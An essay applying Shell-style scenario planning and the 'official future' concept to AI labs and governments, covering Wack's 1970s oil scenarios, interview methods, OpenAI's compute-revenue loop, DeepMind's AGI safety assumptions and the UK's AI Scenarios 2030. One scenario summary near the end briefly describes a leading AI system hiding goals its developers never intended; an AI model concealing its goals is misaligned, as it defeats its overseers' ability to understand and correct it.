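# Challenging the "official future": van der Heijden's scenario method in AI strategy

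## What an official future is, and how Shell learned to challenge one

Scenario planning is a way of making strategy that does without a single forecast. Planners write a handful of plausible, internally consistent stories about how the world around an organisation could develop, and managers ask how their strategy would fare in each. The technique came out of American nuclear war planning after 1945, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Its usual target is the "official future", meaning the expectation of the future that an organisation's plans take for granted, whether or not anyone has written it down. (Scenario planners at Oxford call much the same thing a "ghost scenario".)

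Every organisation has an official future, because nobody can commit money without some idea of the world in which it will have to pay off. A company that builds a refinery has bet on years of demand for petrol. An AI lab that orders data centres for models it has not trained yet is making the same sort of bet, and so is a ministry that hires for a problem it expects in ten years. The people who make these commitments discuss the projects themselves, but they may never have discussed the expectations behind them.

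An official future is hard to see partly because it is built into budgets, job descriptions and planning forms, rather than stated in a document somebody could disagree with. In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a system that covered the whole chain from the well to the petrol station six years ahead. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, the French economist who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, wrote that managers had designed it, without noticing, for a world of "more of the same". Anyone who filled in the plan implicitly accepted that oil demand would keep rising.

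The other difficulty is that people interpret the news through what they already expect. Kees van der Heijden, who headed the same division of Shell's planning department after Wack, draws on the neurophysiologist David Ingvar to explain this in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* (1997). People constantly rehearse the future, and the rehearsed stories then filter what they notice. Contrary evidence rarely changes such a story, because people can usually treat it as an exception. Wack cites a review of American economic forecasts which found that forecasters first missed the severe recession of the mid-1970s and then, once they were in it, took it for an "energy spasm".

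Some evidence never comes up. In *Professor Kees van der Heijden*, Bradfield (2021) describes interviewing the managers of a multinational port and cargo company. None of them mentioned 3D printing, which could reduce the shipping of goods, even though the world's first 3D-printed building was less than three miles from their office.

Intelligent people can hold an official future. According to a summary Wack reprints, American executives in early 1971 expected the decade ahead to bring inflation of nearly 4.5% a year, unemployment around 5.5%, and no recession much worse than that of 1960–61. The list seems sober, even slightly gloomy, but it includes nothing about oil.

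### The announced future and the assumed one

Organisations also publish futures that they don't necessarily plan on. *Official future*, an online note on the vocabulary of futures studies, gives the example of a carmaker that releases a timeline and a glossy video about self-driving cars. Its managers may not believe the timeline, but they publish it because it pleases shareholders and customers, or because they hope to change what the public expects. According to the note, the trouble starts when people inside the company confuse the published future with the one the company plans on.

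The note uses "official future" only for the future an organization announces, whereas planners usually mean the future it assumes. The note also quotes a definition, under the title of an essay by Nils Gilman, that is closer to the planners' sense and refers to shared assumptions that usually go unstated. The assumed future is the one that matters for strategy, because that is the one organizations spend money on. For example, a carmaker that announces driverless taxis while signing long contracts for steering wheels is really planning for cars with human drivers.

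The evidence for who coined the phrase "official future" is thin, and there is no good reason to credit van der Heijden. O'Keefe (2000), in *Planning for Multiple Futures*, credits Peter Schwartz, another former Shell planner, whose book *The Art of the Long View* appeared in 1991. In O'Keefe's paraphrase, the phrase means the most likely scenario or the one the organisation most desires, which blurs a forecast with a wish. The journalist Art Kleiner used it in the title of a 1992 article, "The End of the Official Future", about why the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric had stopped building nuclear plants. *Scenario Planning*, the bibliography in a later edition of Schwartz's book, lists the article. Wack's 1985 article and van der Heijden's 1997 paper describe the idea without using the phrase. So does Bradfield's account of the 2005 edition of van der Heijden's book, in which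 planners begin by drawing out what managers already believe.

### Shell's first scenarios, and why nobody acted

Shell's planners saw the problem in a study of the year 2000, which concluded that the oil business could not simply keep expanding and that a market long used to oversupply would become a sellers' market. In a second exercise, a dozen of the largest operating companies and business sectors looked fifteen years ahead. They reached the same view and added that Gulf producers would have reason to hold back output. If they were right, a six-year plan built on steady growth was worthless. In 1971 Shell began trying scenarios alongside its old planning system.

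Wack describes four scenarios in the first set. Scenario I was "surprise-free", Shell's name for a scenario in which present trends and shared expectations continue. The planners took it almost unchanged from the existing plans. In Scenario II, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take after a renegotiation due in 1975, which weakened growth and demand. In Scenario III, the world economy grew at half the rate of Scenario I, and in Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took business from oil.

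The scenarios met the usual standards, since they covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. Wack rejects planners' usual explanation that managers cannot cope with uncertainty. These managers routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry, but for drilling they had geology, comparable rock formations and known ways to spread the risk. The scenarios contained raw uncertainty (growth might be high or low) and no theory for judging it.

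So the planners looked for what they could predict. Wack calls these things "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen also knows that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days after that.

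Shell's planners expected the position of the producing countries to determine the supply of oil. For each country, they asked how much oil it had and how much revenue its economy could usefully absorb. No country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. Saudi Arabia had the reserves, but beyond a certain output it would earn money it could not spend, and inflation would erode the surplus in the bank, so it made more sense to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but the planners projected that its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which it would do better to push for higher prices than for higher volume. Meanwhile, American natural gas production was levelling off, nuclear plants were arriving late, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by some 20% a year. The need for imported oil was about to rise faster than ever, while the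 countries that could meet it had good reasons to limit production.

### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. The A scenarios started from a disruption of oil supply, which the planners placed in 1975, and differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody dealt with it. Wack's team thought this family was much more likely, but knew it clashed with the view then prevailing at Shell, which Wack sums up as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets".

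Wack used the B scenarios, which he called "challenge scenarios", to show what would have to be true for the official future to come about. All of them assumed, as the managers did, that there would somehow be enough oil. In B1, this required about ten years of low economic growth, which voters and governments would not put up with. In B2, everyone muddled through on goodwill and foresight, and Wack admits that his team could not rationally justify it.

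B3 kept growth high and supply ample, and the planners nicknamed it the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the reserves needed for 1985 at 30% in each oil province, and the scenario required success in all of them at once. Wack describes the chance of that only as "very small", but with just three provinces and independent odds, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Output would then have to reach 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. The Saudi figure was above the 20 million expected under "oil company logic", and the planners already thought 20 million was politically out of the question.

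The second, political miracle was that every major producer, including countries that had no use for the extra money, would run down its one valuable resource to suit its customers. The third was that the world would be lucky enough to get through the period without a war in the region, a serious accident or an unexpected peak in demand, since B3 left nobody with the spare oil that had ended earlier crises.

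The argument is a good one because it rests on managers' own assumptions rather than on someone else's forecast. Managers can dismiss a forecast of change by replying that planners always predict change. A list of their own assumptions is harder to dismiss, particularly when their own geologists supplied the odds.

Wack says the presentation caught top management's attention mainly because the B scenarios undermined assumptions many of them relied on. Management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The planners then took the scenarios to the next level of managers, who sat through unusually long meetings and seemed to like them.

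Over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard, although the rest had found it interesting.

### What the planners changed in 1973

This shocked the planners and led Wack to the idea he is best known for. Managers base their decisions on a mental picture of the world, which he calls the "microcosm", and those in the same company share one. Managers at Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the same steel market differently, and each company acted sensibly given its managers' view. Even a good report won't affect managers' decisions unless it changes this picture. So the planners, who had been trying to write a document that wouldn't embarrass them later, began trying to change how managers saw the world.

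Shell's planners made the disruption the new surprise-free scenario, replacing the old official future as the default. They dropped the B family, since the world economy was booming and the miracles were no closer. For executives who still wanted to build refineries and tankers, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. They also told each part of the company what the change meant for its own work. The exploration side would lose most of its concessions, and the refining and marketing side would soon become a low-growth industry. Managers would no longer be able to count on oil demand outgrowing the economy, as they always had, to absorb any overbuilding within a year or two.

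Wack says this worked, but he adds that the events of October 1973, when the oil embargo began, soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. The scenarios and the embargo came in the same year, and his account doesn't show how many of the other two thirds would have changed without the embargo.

### What historians make of the story

All of this comes from Wack's own account, written more than a decade later, and retellings have exaggerated it. Monitor Institute's *What If?*, a 2004 guide for charities, states flatly that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the embargo. Wack's claim is more modest, since his scenarios placed a supply crisis in 1975 and it came two years earlier.

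Historians who have gone through the archives are even more sceptical. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, writes of "hyperbole" and "mythologization" in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. She also argues that Shell, which feared regulation and nationalisation, used the scenarios to persuade governments and the public, as well as its own managers, that the world would go on needing multinational oil companies. On this reading, Shell visited governments to lobby them as much as to warn them. The two aims are compatible, but anyone judging a company's published scenario about its own industry, including an AI lab's, should ask which future the company wants readers to take for granted.

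The sharpest doubt comes from Bretton Fosbrook, a historian of science, whose *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) argues that scenario planning gained its standing through the "thought leadership" industry of the late twentieth century and the charisma of its practitioners. Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) reports that Fosbrook also suspects Wack's scenarios may not really have affected Shell's operations. Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers and British government records, concludes instead that the scenarios did influence the company and, less directly, the British government's response to the crisis. However, his subject is British government energy policy, not Shell's investments. He confirms that an earlier presentation, in June 1971, had little effect on Wack's colleagues. He also notes that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages,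 so Shell was not alone in expecting trouble.

Turnbull adds a detail that Wack's article omits. Before the 1972 presentation, the planners withdrew to a monastery in France, where they planned to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days, until the tension broke and the executives became open to persuasion. The B scenarios may have won partly because of this tactic, rather than on their logic alone.

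The fair reading, I would have to be shown otherwise to abandon

 it, is that the scenarios changed what Shell's top management talked about, and that their effect on what the company built remains unproven. Van der Heijden, who had every reason to claim more, concedes that outside a few celebrated cases Shell found it hard to show a clear link between scenarios and better performance. The company kept using them anyway, because it thought they improved the conversation.

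### Strategy as a conversation

Van der Heijden's main addition was the idea that strategy forms in a "strategic conversation", the continuing talk through which people in an organisation make sense of events and decide what to do. In the textbook view, by contrast, somebody decides on a strategy and other people carry it out. Part of the conversation is formal, such as budget rounds, project reviews and strategy meetings. The rest happens over lunch, in corridors and on the golf course. Managers can set the agenda for the formal part, but they have little control over the informal part, which strongly influences what people believe.

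This suggests that two thirds of Shell's decision centres could enjoy a presentation and carry on as before partly because managers discussed the scenarios in meetings but not in informal conversation. Van der Heijden writes that Shell later addressed this by requiring anyone who put a new proposal to top management to evaluate its economics against the current set of scenarios. Managers had to consult the scenario book whenever they wanted money, and its stories became part of ordinary conversation.

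He also explains how an official future becomes entrenched. People act on their picture of the world, learn from what happens, and adjust the picture. When colleagues are closely linked, their pictures overlap, so they make similar plans and have similar experiences, which makes the pictures overlap more. Deviant ideas drop out, and the end result is groupthink. When the links are loose, people plan without much regard to each other, have different experiences and drift further apart, until the organisation fragments. Both processes reinforce themselves, so an organisation left alone will tend towards one or the other. A fragmented organisation presumably has several official futures, one for each department.

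Most management tools bring people's views closer together, which reduces fragmentation but makes groupthink worse. Van der Heijden values scenarios because they require more than one view. In the first phase of a scenario discussion, participants collect ideas, including some from outsiders, and may not yet try to reach agreement. In the second, they work the ideas into a few story lines. Someone who thinks demand will collapse can help write a story in which it does, without first having to convince the others that it will. This makes several views legitimate at once, so holding an unpopular one is no longer a political act. Van der Heijden acknowledges that the method requires slack in the organisation and a culture in which people can be wrong without being punished.

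Giving every view a place among the scenarios is also hard to reconcile with what Wack did. The B scenarios were meant to destroy the managers' view, not to make it legitimate, and by 1973 the planners were treating the disruption as certain and arguing only about its timing and consequences. Van der Heijden, by contrast, thinks that the idea of a "most likely scenario" contradicts the method. If planners really have found a predetermined element, including every view helps preserve the old official future. In the first set of scenarios, the managers' own outlook appeared as Scenario I, and they could agree with it and go back to work. But if the planners are mistaken about what is predetermined, Wack's approach only replaces one official future with another, held with more confidence. Shell's planners had reserve figures and national budgets to support their certainty, and they still got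 the date wrong by two years.

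## How to write down the official future of an AI lab or government

A written official future is a short list of claims about the outside world, each of which could turn out to be false. "Customers will keep paying extra for the newest model" belongs on the list, but "We will lead the world in AI" doesn't, because it is an aim. Planners can't get the list just by asking managers for it, because managers who could state their assumptions would probably have argued about them already.

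Global Business Network, the consultancy Peter Schwartz co-founded, gives a sensible order of work in *What If?*, its guide for charities. Planners interview people inside the organisation, read its existing strategy, and draft a list of the assumptions they find. They show the draft to the people they interviewed, who each note what they agree and disagree with. Then they test it with outsiders who know the field. The decision-makers discuss the draft only after these steps, with everyone's objections in front of them.

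### Interviews

According to van der Heijden, the manager being interviewed sets the agenda, and the interviewer looks for subjects the manager feels insecure, puzzled or worried about. Interviewers often open by asking which three questions the manager would put to an oracle who could answer anything.

People's questions reveal what they think is settled. Suppose a research director asks the oracle which lab will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The director has assumed that some lab will build it. The interviewer should write down the question and, beside it, the assumption behind it. Global Business Network's guide also suggests asking directly what the interviewee believes is predetermined for the period ahead.

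*The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's handbook for this work, has seven interview questions derived from Shell's. One replaces Shell's oracle with a time traveller. The others cover a good outcome, a bad outcome, what would have to change inside the organisation, how it reached its current position, which decisions are due soon, and what the interviewee would do without constraints. Each interview takes about an hour, ideally with two interviewers, and quotations must be anonymous. The first 12 to 15 internal interviews usually reveal most of the strategic issues.

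In a post republished by The Good Men Project, a futurist approves of the seven questions but finds two faults in them. People struggle to answer the oracle question without a warm-up, and they are asked about their own organisation before they have described the world around it. The futurist's revised version starts with the main forces of the past 20 or 30 years and asks the oracle question near the end. This order looks better for writing down an official future, because anyone who explains the past 30 years already reveals what they think will drive the next ten.

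Interviews often miss what nobody thinks about, like the 3D printing that Bradfield's port managers never mentioned. To catch such gaps, outsiders can list developments beforehand, and the interviewers can then check which ones never came up. Interviews can also show that the scenario exercise shouldn't go ahead. In Singapore, several managers used their interviews with Bradfield to complain about the chief executive, who had hoped that scenarios would unite the team. Bradfield and the chief executive agreed to postpone the project until the team had settled its quarrels.

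### Counting answers and reading documents

*Killing the Official Future*, an article for research managers, describes counting how often each trend comes up in the interviews. Typically, at least half of the participants recognise the same six to ten trends, and another 20 to 30 come up more than once. The planners report the larger set back to the organisation to show its members what they collectively expect.

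The count makes it harder for planners to present their own opinions as everyone's, but a threshold of one half can hide disagreement between departments. If planners interview 12 researchers and 8 policy staff, an assumption shared by all the policy staff but none of the researchers scores 40% and is left off the main list, so it helps to count by department as well. A count also misses assumptions so obvious that people don't mention them.

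The article is also an unintended warning. Its example of an outdated official future is the car industry's belief that people will keep driving their own cars. Apple was rumoured to be developing an electric car at the time, and the article comes close to inviting readers to bet on the company, which gave up the project in 2024.

Documents can reveal assumptions that people have stopped noticing, especially when those assumptions are numbers. *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) describes how British rails, designed for air no hotter than 27°C, bent in July 2022 when the air temperature passed 40°C for the first time. The design limit implied that the climate would stay the same, an assumption no one would have proposed at a strategy meeting.

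A planner can find an AI lab's official future in its computing contracts, hiring plans and accounts. A lab that spreads the cost of its chips over six years, for example, has assumed that six-year-old chips will still earn money. For each large commitment, the planner asks what the world would have to be like for the money to be well spent. Standard planning exercises are worth examining in the same way. Lang and Ramírez point out that a list of strengths and weaknesses, a map of influential stakeholders or a war game is usually based on a single assumed future. A lab's good relations with today's regulator, for instance, are a strength only while that regulator matters.

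Documents leave out doubts. Board minutes, for example, record decisions but rarely the objections that people chose not to raise. Published strategies may also describe the future an organization announces rather than the one it assumes, so its budget is better evidence of its assumptions than its speeches are.

### Fazer and Unum

*A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies that started from the ghost scenario. One of them, the Finnish food company Fazer, had first asked what it would do if sales volumes or margins fell sharply. These questions were about Fazer itself and didn't stretch anyone's thinking. Its planners then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that all the managers agreed the business held, many about raw materials. In March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days on eight of these assumptions.

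One result was that Fazer's team stopped treating climate change mainly as a matter of cutting the company's emissions. They now also had to consider a future in which such countermeasures failed and the crops Fazer buys suffered badly.

Unum's British subsidiary, which sells income protection and other insurance through employers, began its scenario exercise in January 2025. Its executives mostly expected present trends to continue and AI to disrupt employment moderately. The planners grouped the assumptions under 15 topics. The two they chose to test were how far AI would change the demand for workers and how much the government would intervene, above all in the labour market. They ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives, set in 2040, although the strategy ran only to 2030.

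The AI assumption was a good choice, since an insurer that covers employees loses business if employers need fewer of them. But "moderate" is too vague to test. Unum's planners would have had a more precise assumption if they had asked executives how many insured jobs they expected to disappear, and by when.

The evidence that this method works is weak. Ramírez and colleagues are describing their own method, and two of the four work at the companies concerned. They have no comparison group, and they don't name a decision that either company reversed. They also give two accounts of where Unum's assumptions came from. In one passage they cite strategy documents, board minutes and announcements, and in another they cite a survey and interviews with executives. Perhaps Unum used all of them, but the difference matters to anyone copying the procedure, because documents miss different things than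 surveys and interviews do.

### The business idea of an AI lab

Van der Heijden uses the "business idea" to show which assumptions an organisation most depends on, which a list of them doesn't show. The business idea is a diagram of the loop by which an organisation creates value and earns the resources to continue. A distinctive competence that others find hard to copy lets the organisation offer customers something they value at a price above its cost. The surplus pays to maintain that competence and build new ones.

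Managers draw the diagram together, usually over several rounds. They start by asking why a customer would choose them over a competitor, then ask why again of each answer until they reach something that only past or present investment can explain. Then they connect that investment to the surplus that pays for it. Bradfield did this with an Indian toolmaker that had put its money into products and factories and left marketing to its distributors, assuming everyone already knew its tools. Testing the diagram against scenarios showed clearly that the company now had to spend on marketing as well.

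A government body can draw one too. Van der Heijden defines the customer as whoever has the power to choose. For a public agency, that may be the ministry that funds it.

AI labs have made the exercise easier by publishing their loops. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes as OpenAI's chief financial officer that computing power yields better models, better models bring wider use, wider use brings revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power:

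revenue → compute → better models → adoption → revenue

Friar supports this with three years of figures. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. The ratio was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. This could mean that compute limited sales, as she believes, or that OpenAI bought about as much compute as its expected sales would justify.

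Every link in the loop depends on the outside world:

- **Revenue to compute.** Chipmakers, power companies and builders have to deliver. Investors have to help as well, because van der Heijden's loop runs on surplus and Friar's runs on revenue, which is a different thing. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), also by Friar, lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as support for growth.
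- **Compute to better models.** This holds only as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, which no lab can decide.
- **Better models to adoption and revenue.** Customers have to find uses worth paying for, and competitors mustn't offer much the same thing for less. Estrada (2026), in *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*, reports Friar's own view that most organisations use only a little of what AI can do. That could mean years of growth to come, or it could mean that this link is weak.

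The loop also lacks a distinctive competence, because rivals can buy compute too. Van der Heijden's cautionary example is Osborne, which made the first portable computers and disappeared once Compaq copied the idea. A later statement, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), describes chips, data centres, models and products as one system in which each layer strengthens the next. That system might be a distinctive competence, but OpenAI's managers would have to ask whether Google could claim the same.

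### Assumptions in three published texts

Outsiders can try the same reading with published documents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI and lists the assumptions behind it. In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), OpenAI argues for continued investment in infrastructure. Outsiders studying a government could use the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025).

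| Text | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Today's approach to building AI will stay dominant for the foreseeable future | Stated |
| | AI will not stop improving at human level | Stated |
| | Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Stated |
| | Abilities will not jump suddenly while compute and research effort grow gradually | Stated |
| | Developers can control who gets dangerous abilities | Inferred from the plan to restrict access |
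| OpenAI | Better AI brings wider use, which supports more investment | Stated |
| | Demand is predictable enough to build for years ahead | Inferred from how early construction must start |
| | Investors and partners will keep paying for what revenue does not cover | Inferred from the sources of money it names |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | AI is a race that the United States can and must win | Stated |
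| | AI will complement American workers rather than replace them | Stated |
| | Keeping advanced chips from rivals will slow them enough to matter | Inferred from its export controls |

The inferred entries are guesses. OpenAI may have a private plan for the year investors lose patience, and an outsider can't tell whether it does or has overlooked the possibility. Outsiders should treat these entries as questions to put to the organisation. Sometimes the text hints at an answer. The White House plan says that AI will complement workers but also proposes retraining for people who lose their jobs to it, so at least some of its writers weren't relying on the first claim.

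Shah and colleagues pair each assumption with what it means for their plan, a practice every organisation could copy. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, they favour safety measures that engineers can add quickly to current training methods. Because they expect no sudden jumps, they think they can find their mistakes by testing as models improve. They also consider that they may be wrong about today's approach to AI. If it stalls, much of their work would lose its relevance, but so would much of the danger. If a different approach replaces it, they would need to rethink the plan fundamentally.

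It's hard to say what would count as a different approach, though. Shah and colleagues define the current one as more compute and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms, which would cover almost anything a lab is likely to try. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it more narrowly as large transformers (the neural networks behind today's language models) that developers train mostly on human-generated data, fine-tune, and then freeze. A model that kept learning after release would easily fit the first description but not the second. An organisation that relies on this assumption should write down in advance what evidence would lead it to abandon the assumption.

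Shah and colleagues also make an assumption that they don't list. They set aside "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it forms new concepts while running, partly because models seemed far behind people at this kind of learning. As evidence they cite ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had gone from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of a later version, ARC-AGI-3, after engineers improved how the surrounding system retained the model's reasoning and managed context. The model itself had not changed. The higher score isn't evidence of goal drift, and ARC-AGI-3 is a different test from the one they cite. Still, Shah and colleagues call for continued monitoring of this ability, and someone should be assigned to do it.

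### Checking an assumption against evidence

One inferred assumption is that developers can control who gets dangerous abilities. One threat to it is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's restrictions. No measurement could contradict the assumption as worded, so it needs to say how long after a lab restricts an ability outsiders will be unable to download a model with a similar one.

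The relevant measure is the time between a closed model showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that open-weight models trail by three months on general benchmarks and by six months on hacking tests. A plan to restrict hacking abilities should use the six-month figure, because the general one would underestimate the time available by half. The difference between the two figures wouldn't show that the gap was closing, since they measure different abilities.

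A lab couldn't use either figure to work out how far open models are behind its unreleased systems, and benchmarks may not measure the abilities an attacker cares about. But the figures would be good enough to rewrite the assumption. In the supposed case, restricting access gives defenders roughly half a year to fix whatever the new ability can break. Shah and colleagues include rapid patching of critical infrastructure among their measures. Whether defenders can finish in six months is a much better question for a strategy meeting than whether access controls work.

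The lag also matters to OpenAI's loop. OpenAI says infrastructure must be planned years before it is needed, but if the general lag were three months, a customer willing to wait that long could download a model that scores about as well as today's best. Better models could still bring in revenue, because customers may pay for reliability or because, as OpenAI argues, a stronger model that gets the job done the first time can cost less overall. The day before it published that argument, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%. It presents the cut as a benefit of its loop, but a company under pressure from cheap competitors would cut prices too.

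Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so if they lag the frontier by only a few months, that would count against any version of the White House plan's official future in which export controls keep Chinese developers years behind. It wouldn't show that the controls had failed, since nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

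## How to build scenarios that challenge it

A manager can read a list of assumptions, agree that any of them could be wrong, and carry on as before. Scenarios are supposed to make that harder, because a story shows how an assumption might fail and what the world would be like if it did. Choosing which stories to write takes most of the effort.

### Four design rules

The scenarios should include the official future, because managers who can't find their own view among them will suspect that the planners have already decided against it. But if planners just copy the existing plan, as Shell did in 1971, managers can choose the familiar scenario and ignore the others. Planners have to test the official future as rigorously as the other scenarios and list everything that must go right for it to happen, as Wack did with the "three miracles".

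Each alternative scenario should break a particular assumption on the list. A set of scenarios can be varied and vivid without testing the strategy. If a lab is counting on investors to cover the gap between its revenue and its spending, stories about household robots and faked election videos won't test that assumption. Van der Heijden has managers spell out the business idea before anyone chooses the scenario topics, so that the scenarios test what the organisation depends on.

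A scenario also has to explain what causes its events. If a conflict could have broken out in the story and didn't, van der Heijden wants the story to include how people avoided it. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, also ask for absorbing, convincing stories, and compare scenarios to hypotheses. A manager at an AI lab who hears only that "AI progress has stalled by 2030" can do little except agree or disagree. If the cause is a shortage of training data, the lab can fund research on learning from less of it. That research won't help much if progress stalled because a war cut off the supply of chips, and the lab needs other suppliers instead.

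Finally, the story has to stay close to what its users know. Van der Heijden borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the understanding a child can reach with a few hints from a teacher. For managers, the zone contains things they have noticed but can't yet make sense of. Scenarios that stay within what they already understand teach them nothing, and scenarios beyond the zone strike them as "science fiction", entertaining but useless for decisions. One way to stretch the zone is to invite what Wack called "remarkable people", outsiders who know a lot about the subjects where the managers' knowledge is patchy.

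This last rule is awkward for AI, where some of the possibilities that matter most sound like science fiction to a minister. I don't think planners should drop them for that reason. The rule works better as advice to start with something the users have seen, such as a coding agent in their own IT department, and go one step at a time from there. The zone also moves quickly. In early 2024 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding about half the time. By February 2026 they could do the same with tasks that take a person 12 hours. Over that period, a story about an agent that works through the night would have gone from seeming far-fetched to seeming ordinary.

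### Three ways to build a set

Planners usually pick the two uncertainties that matter most, give each two extreme outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories, and complained that this method had crowded out the rest. They credit Wack with creating it, although the 1972 scenarios Wack describes came in two families rather than four combinations of outcomes.

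The method works well when both axes test assumptions in the official future. Suppose a lab's axes are whether larger training runs will keep producing gains and whether investors will keep funding them. The official future is the scenario in which both happen, and each of the other three breaks at least one of these assumptions. But the managers' other assumptions tend to stay unchanged, so if the real threat is a new regulator, all four scenarios may leave it out.

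Morphological analysis handles more factors. Planners list the factors, give each a few possible states, form every combination, and discard those that contradict themselves. With *n* yes-or-no factors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so nine factors give 512. Ruling out one pair of states ("no chips, but enormous training runs") removes a quarter of them, or 128, so a few rules shorten the list quickly. But each rule is someone's opinion about what can't happen, and an official future consists of opinions like these.

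The remaining option is to write one story in great detail. The writer can't skip over causes, and readers can later check the story against events. However, the writer doesn't have to consider a different path, and readers will probably read the story as a prediction.

### The conjunction test

Whichever method planners use, they can check how much an official future asks for by counting its assumptions. Suppose it rests on five, and managers give each an 80% chance of holding. (The numbers are invented, and van der Heijden would object to them, since he thinks nobody can justify a probability for a unique event.) That sounds like a safe plan. But if the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is

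0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so the future in the budget is about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to arrive intact.

Real assumptions are seldom independent. Suppose each of the five is 80% likely. If they are always either all true or all false, the chance that all five hold is 80%. If exactly one is always false, but it can be any of the five, that chance is zero.

As an intermediate case, suppose there is a 75% chance that larger training runs keep yielding worthwhile gains. Each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 35% chance if they don't. Each is still 80% likely overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance that all five hold is now about 58%.

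That is better news for the official future, but the chance that three or more assumptions fail at once has risen from about 6% to 19%. A contingency plan that deals with one failure at a time may therefore be of very little use.

The test applies equally to alternative scenarios. A story that needs five surprising events, each 80% likely, also has a 33% probability, and vivid stories usually need more than five. The other 67% from the first calculation covers every way the official future could fail, so it can't be assigned to any single alternative. Planners can also cheat by splitting assumptions into smaller ones, since ten assumptions at 80% give only 11%. The smaller assumptions should have higher probabilities, but people forget to raise them.

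An organisation that has bet on all five assumptions needs all five to hold, but a scenario that challenges them is useful as long as one of the failures it describes is likely enough to worry about, even if the rest never happens.

### The UK government's five scenarios

Few writers on AI use the phrase "official future", though some describe the same thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Governments and researchers have published several sets of AI scenarios that partly challenge such futures.

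The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures that British departments can use to test their policies. The office made its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extremes, which made 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

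The office used the same method for the new scenarios but rewrote the evidence. It also added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. AI progress slows in two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues in two others, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, it accelerates until AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the leading system hides goals its developers never intended.

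The new scenarios show how far the office's expectations have moved since the earlier set. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, which replaces steady progress with a slowdown. The office merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off, making room for Augmented Growth, a new scenario in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms.

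Augmented Growth is the scenario closest to the government's official future. In its key findings, the office expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. A department would learn more by treating this as a challenge scenario and asking what it requires than by treating it as the one to hope for. For example, allies have to agree on safety standards they can't easily verify, and firms have to keep people involved in most tasks even where competitors might not.

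The office explains causes well. AI ends up about equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for different reasons. Limits on computing power, data and current designs slow progress in Slow Burn, while a conflict that disrupts supply chains slows it in Open Frontier. But the key findings weaken the challenge to the official future. In them, the office expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI, although many companies and countries compete in Open Frontier, so an official who reads only the summary will see the official future repeated.

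None of the office's scenarios covers a future in which AI becomes very capable and few organisations adopt it. The office concedes that law, cost or habit could bring this about, but it generally assumes in its scenarios that better AI means wider use.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

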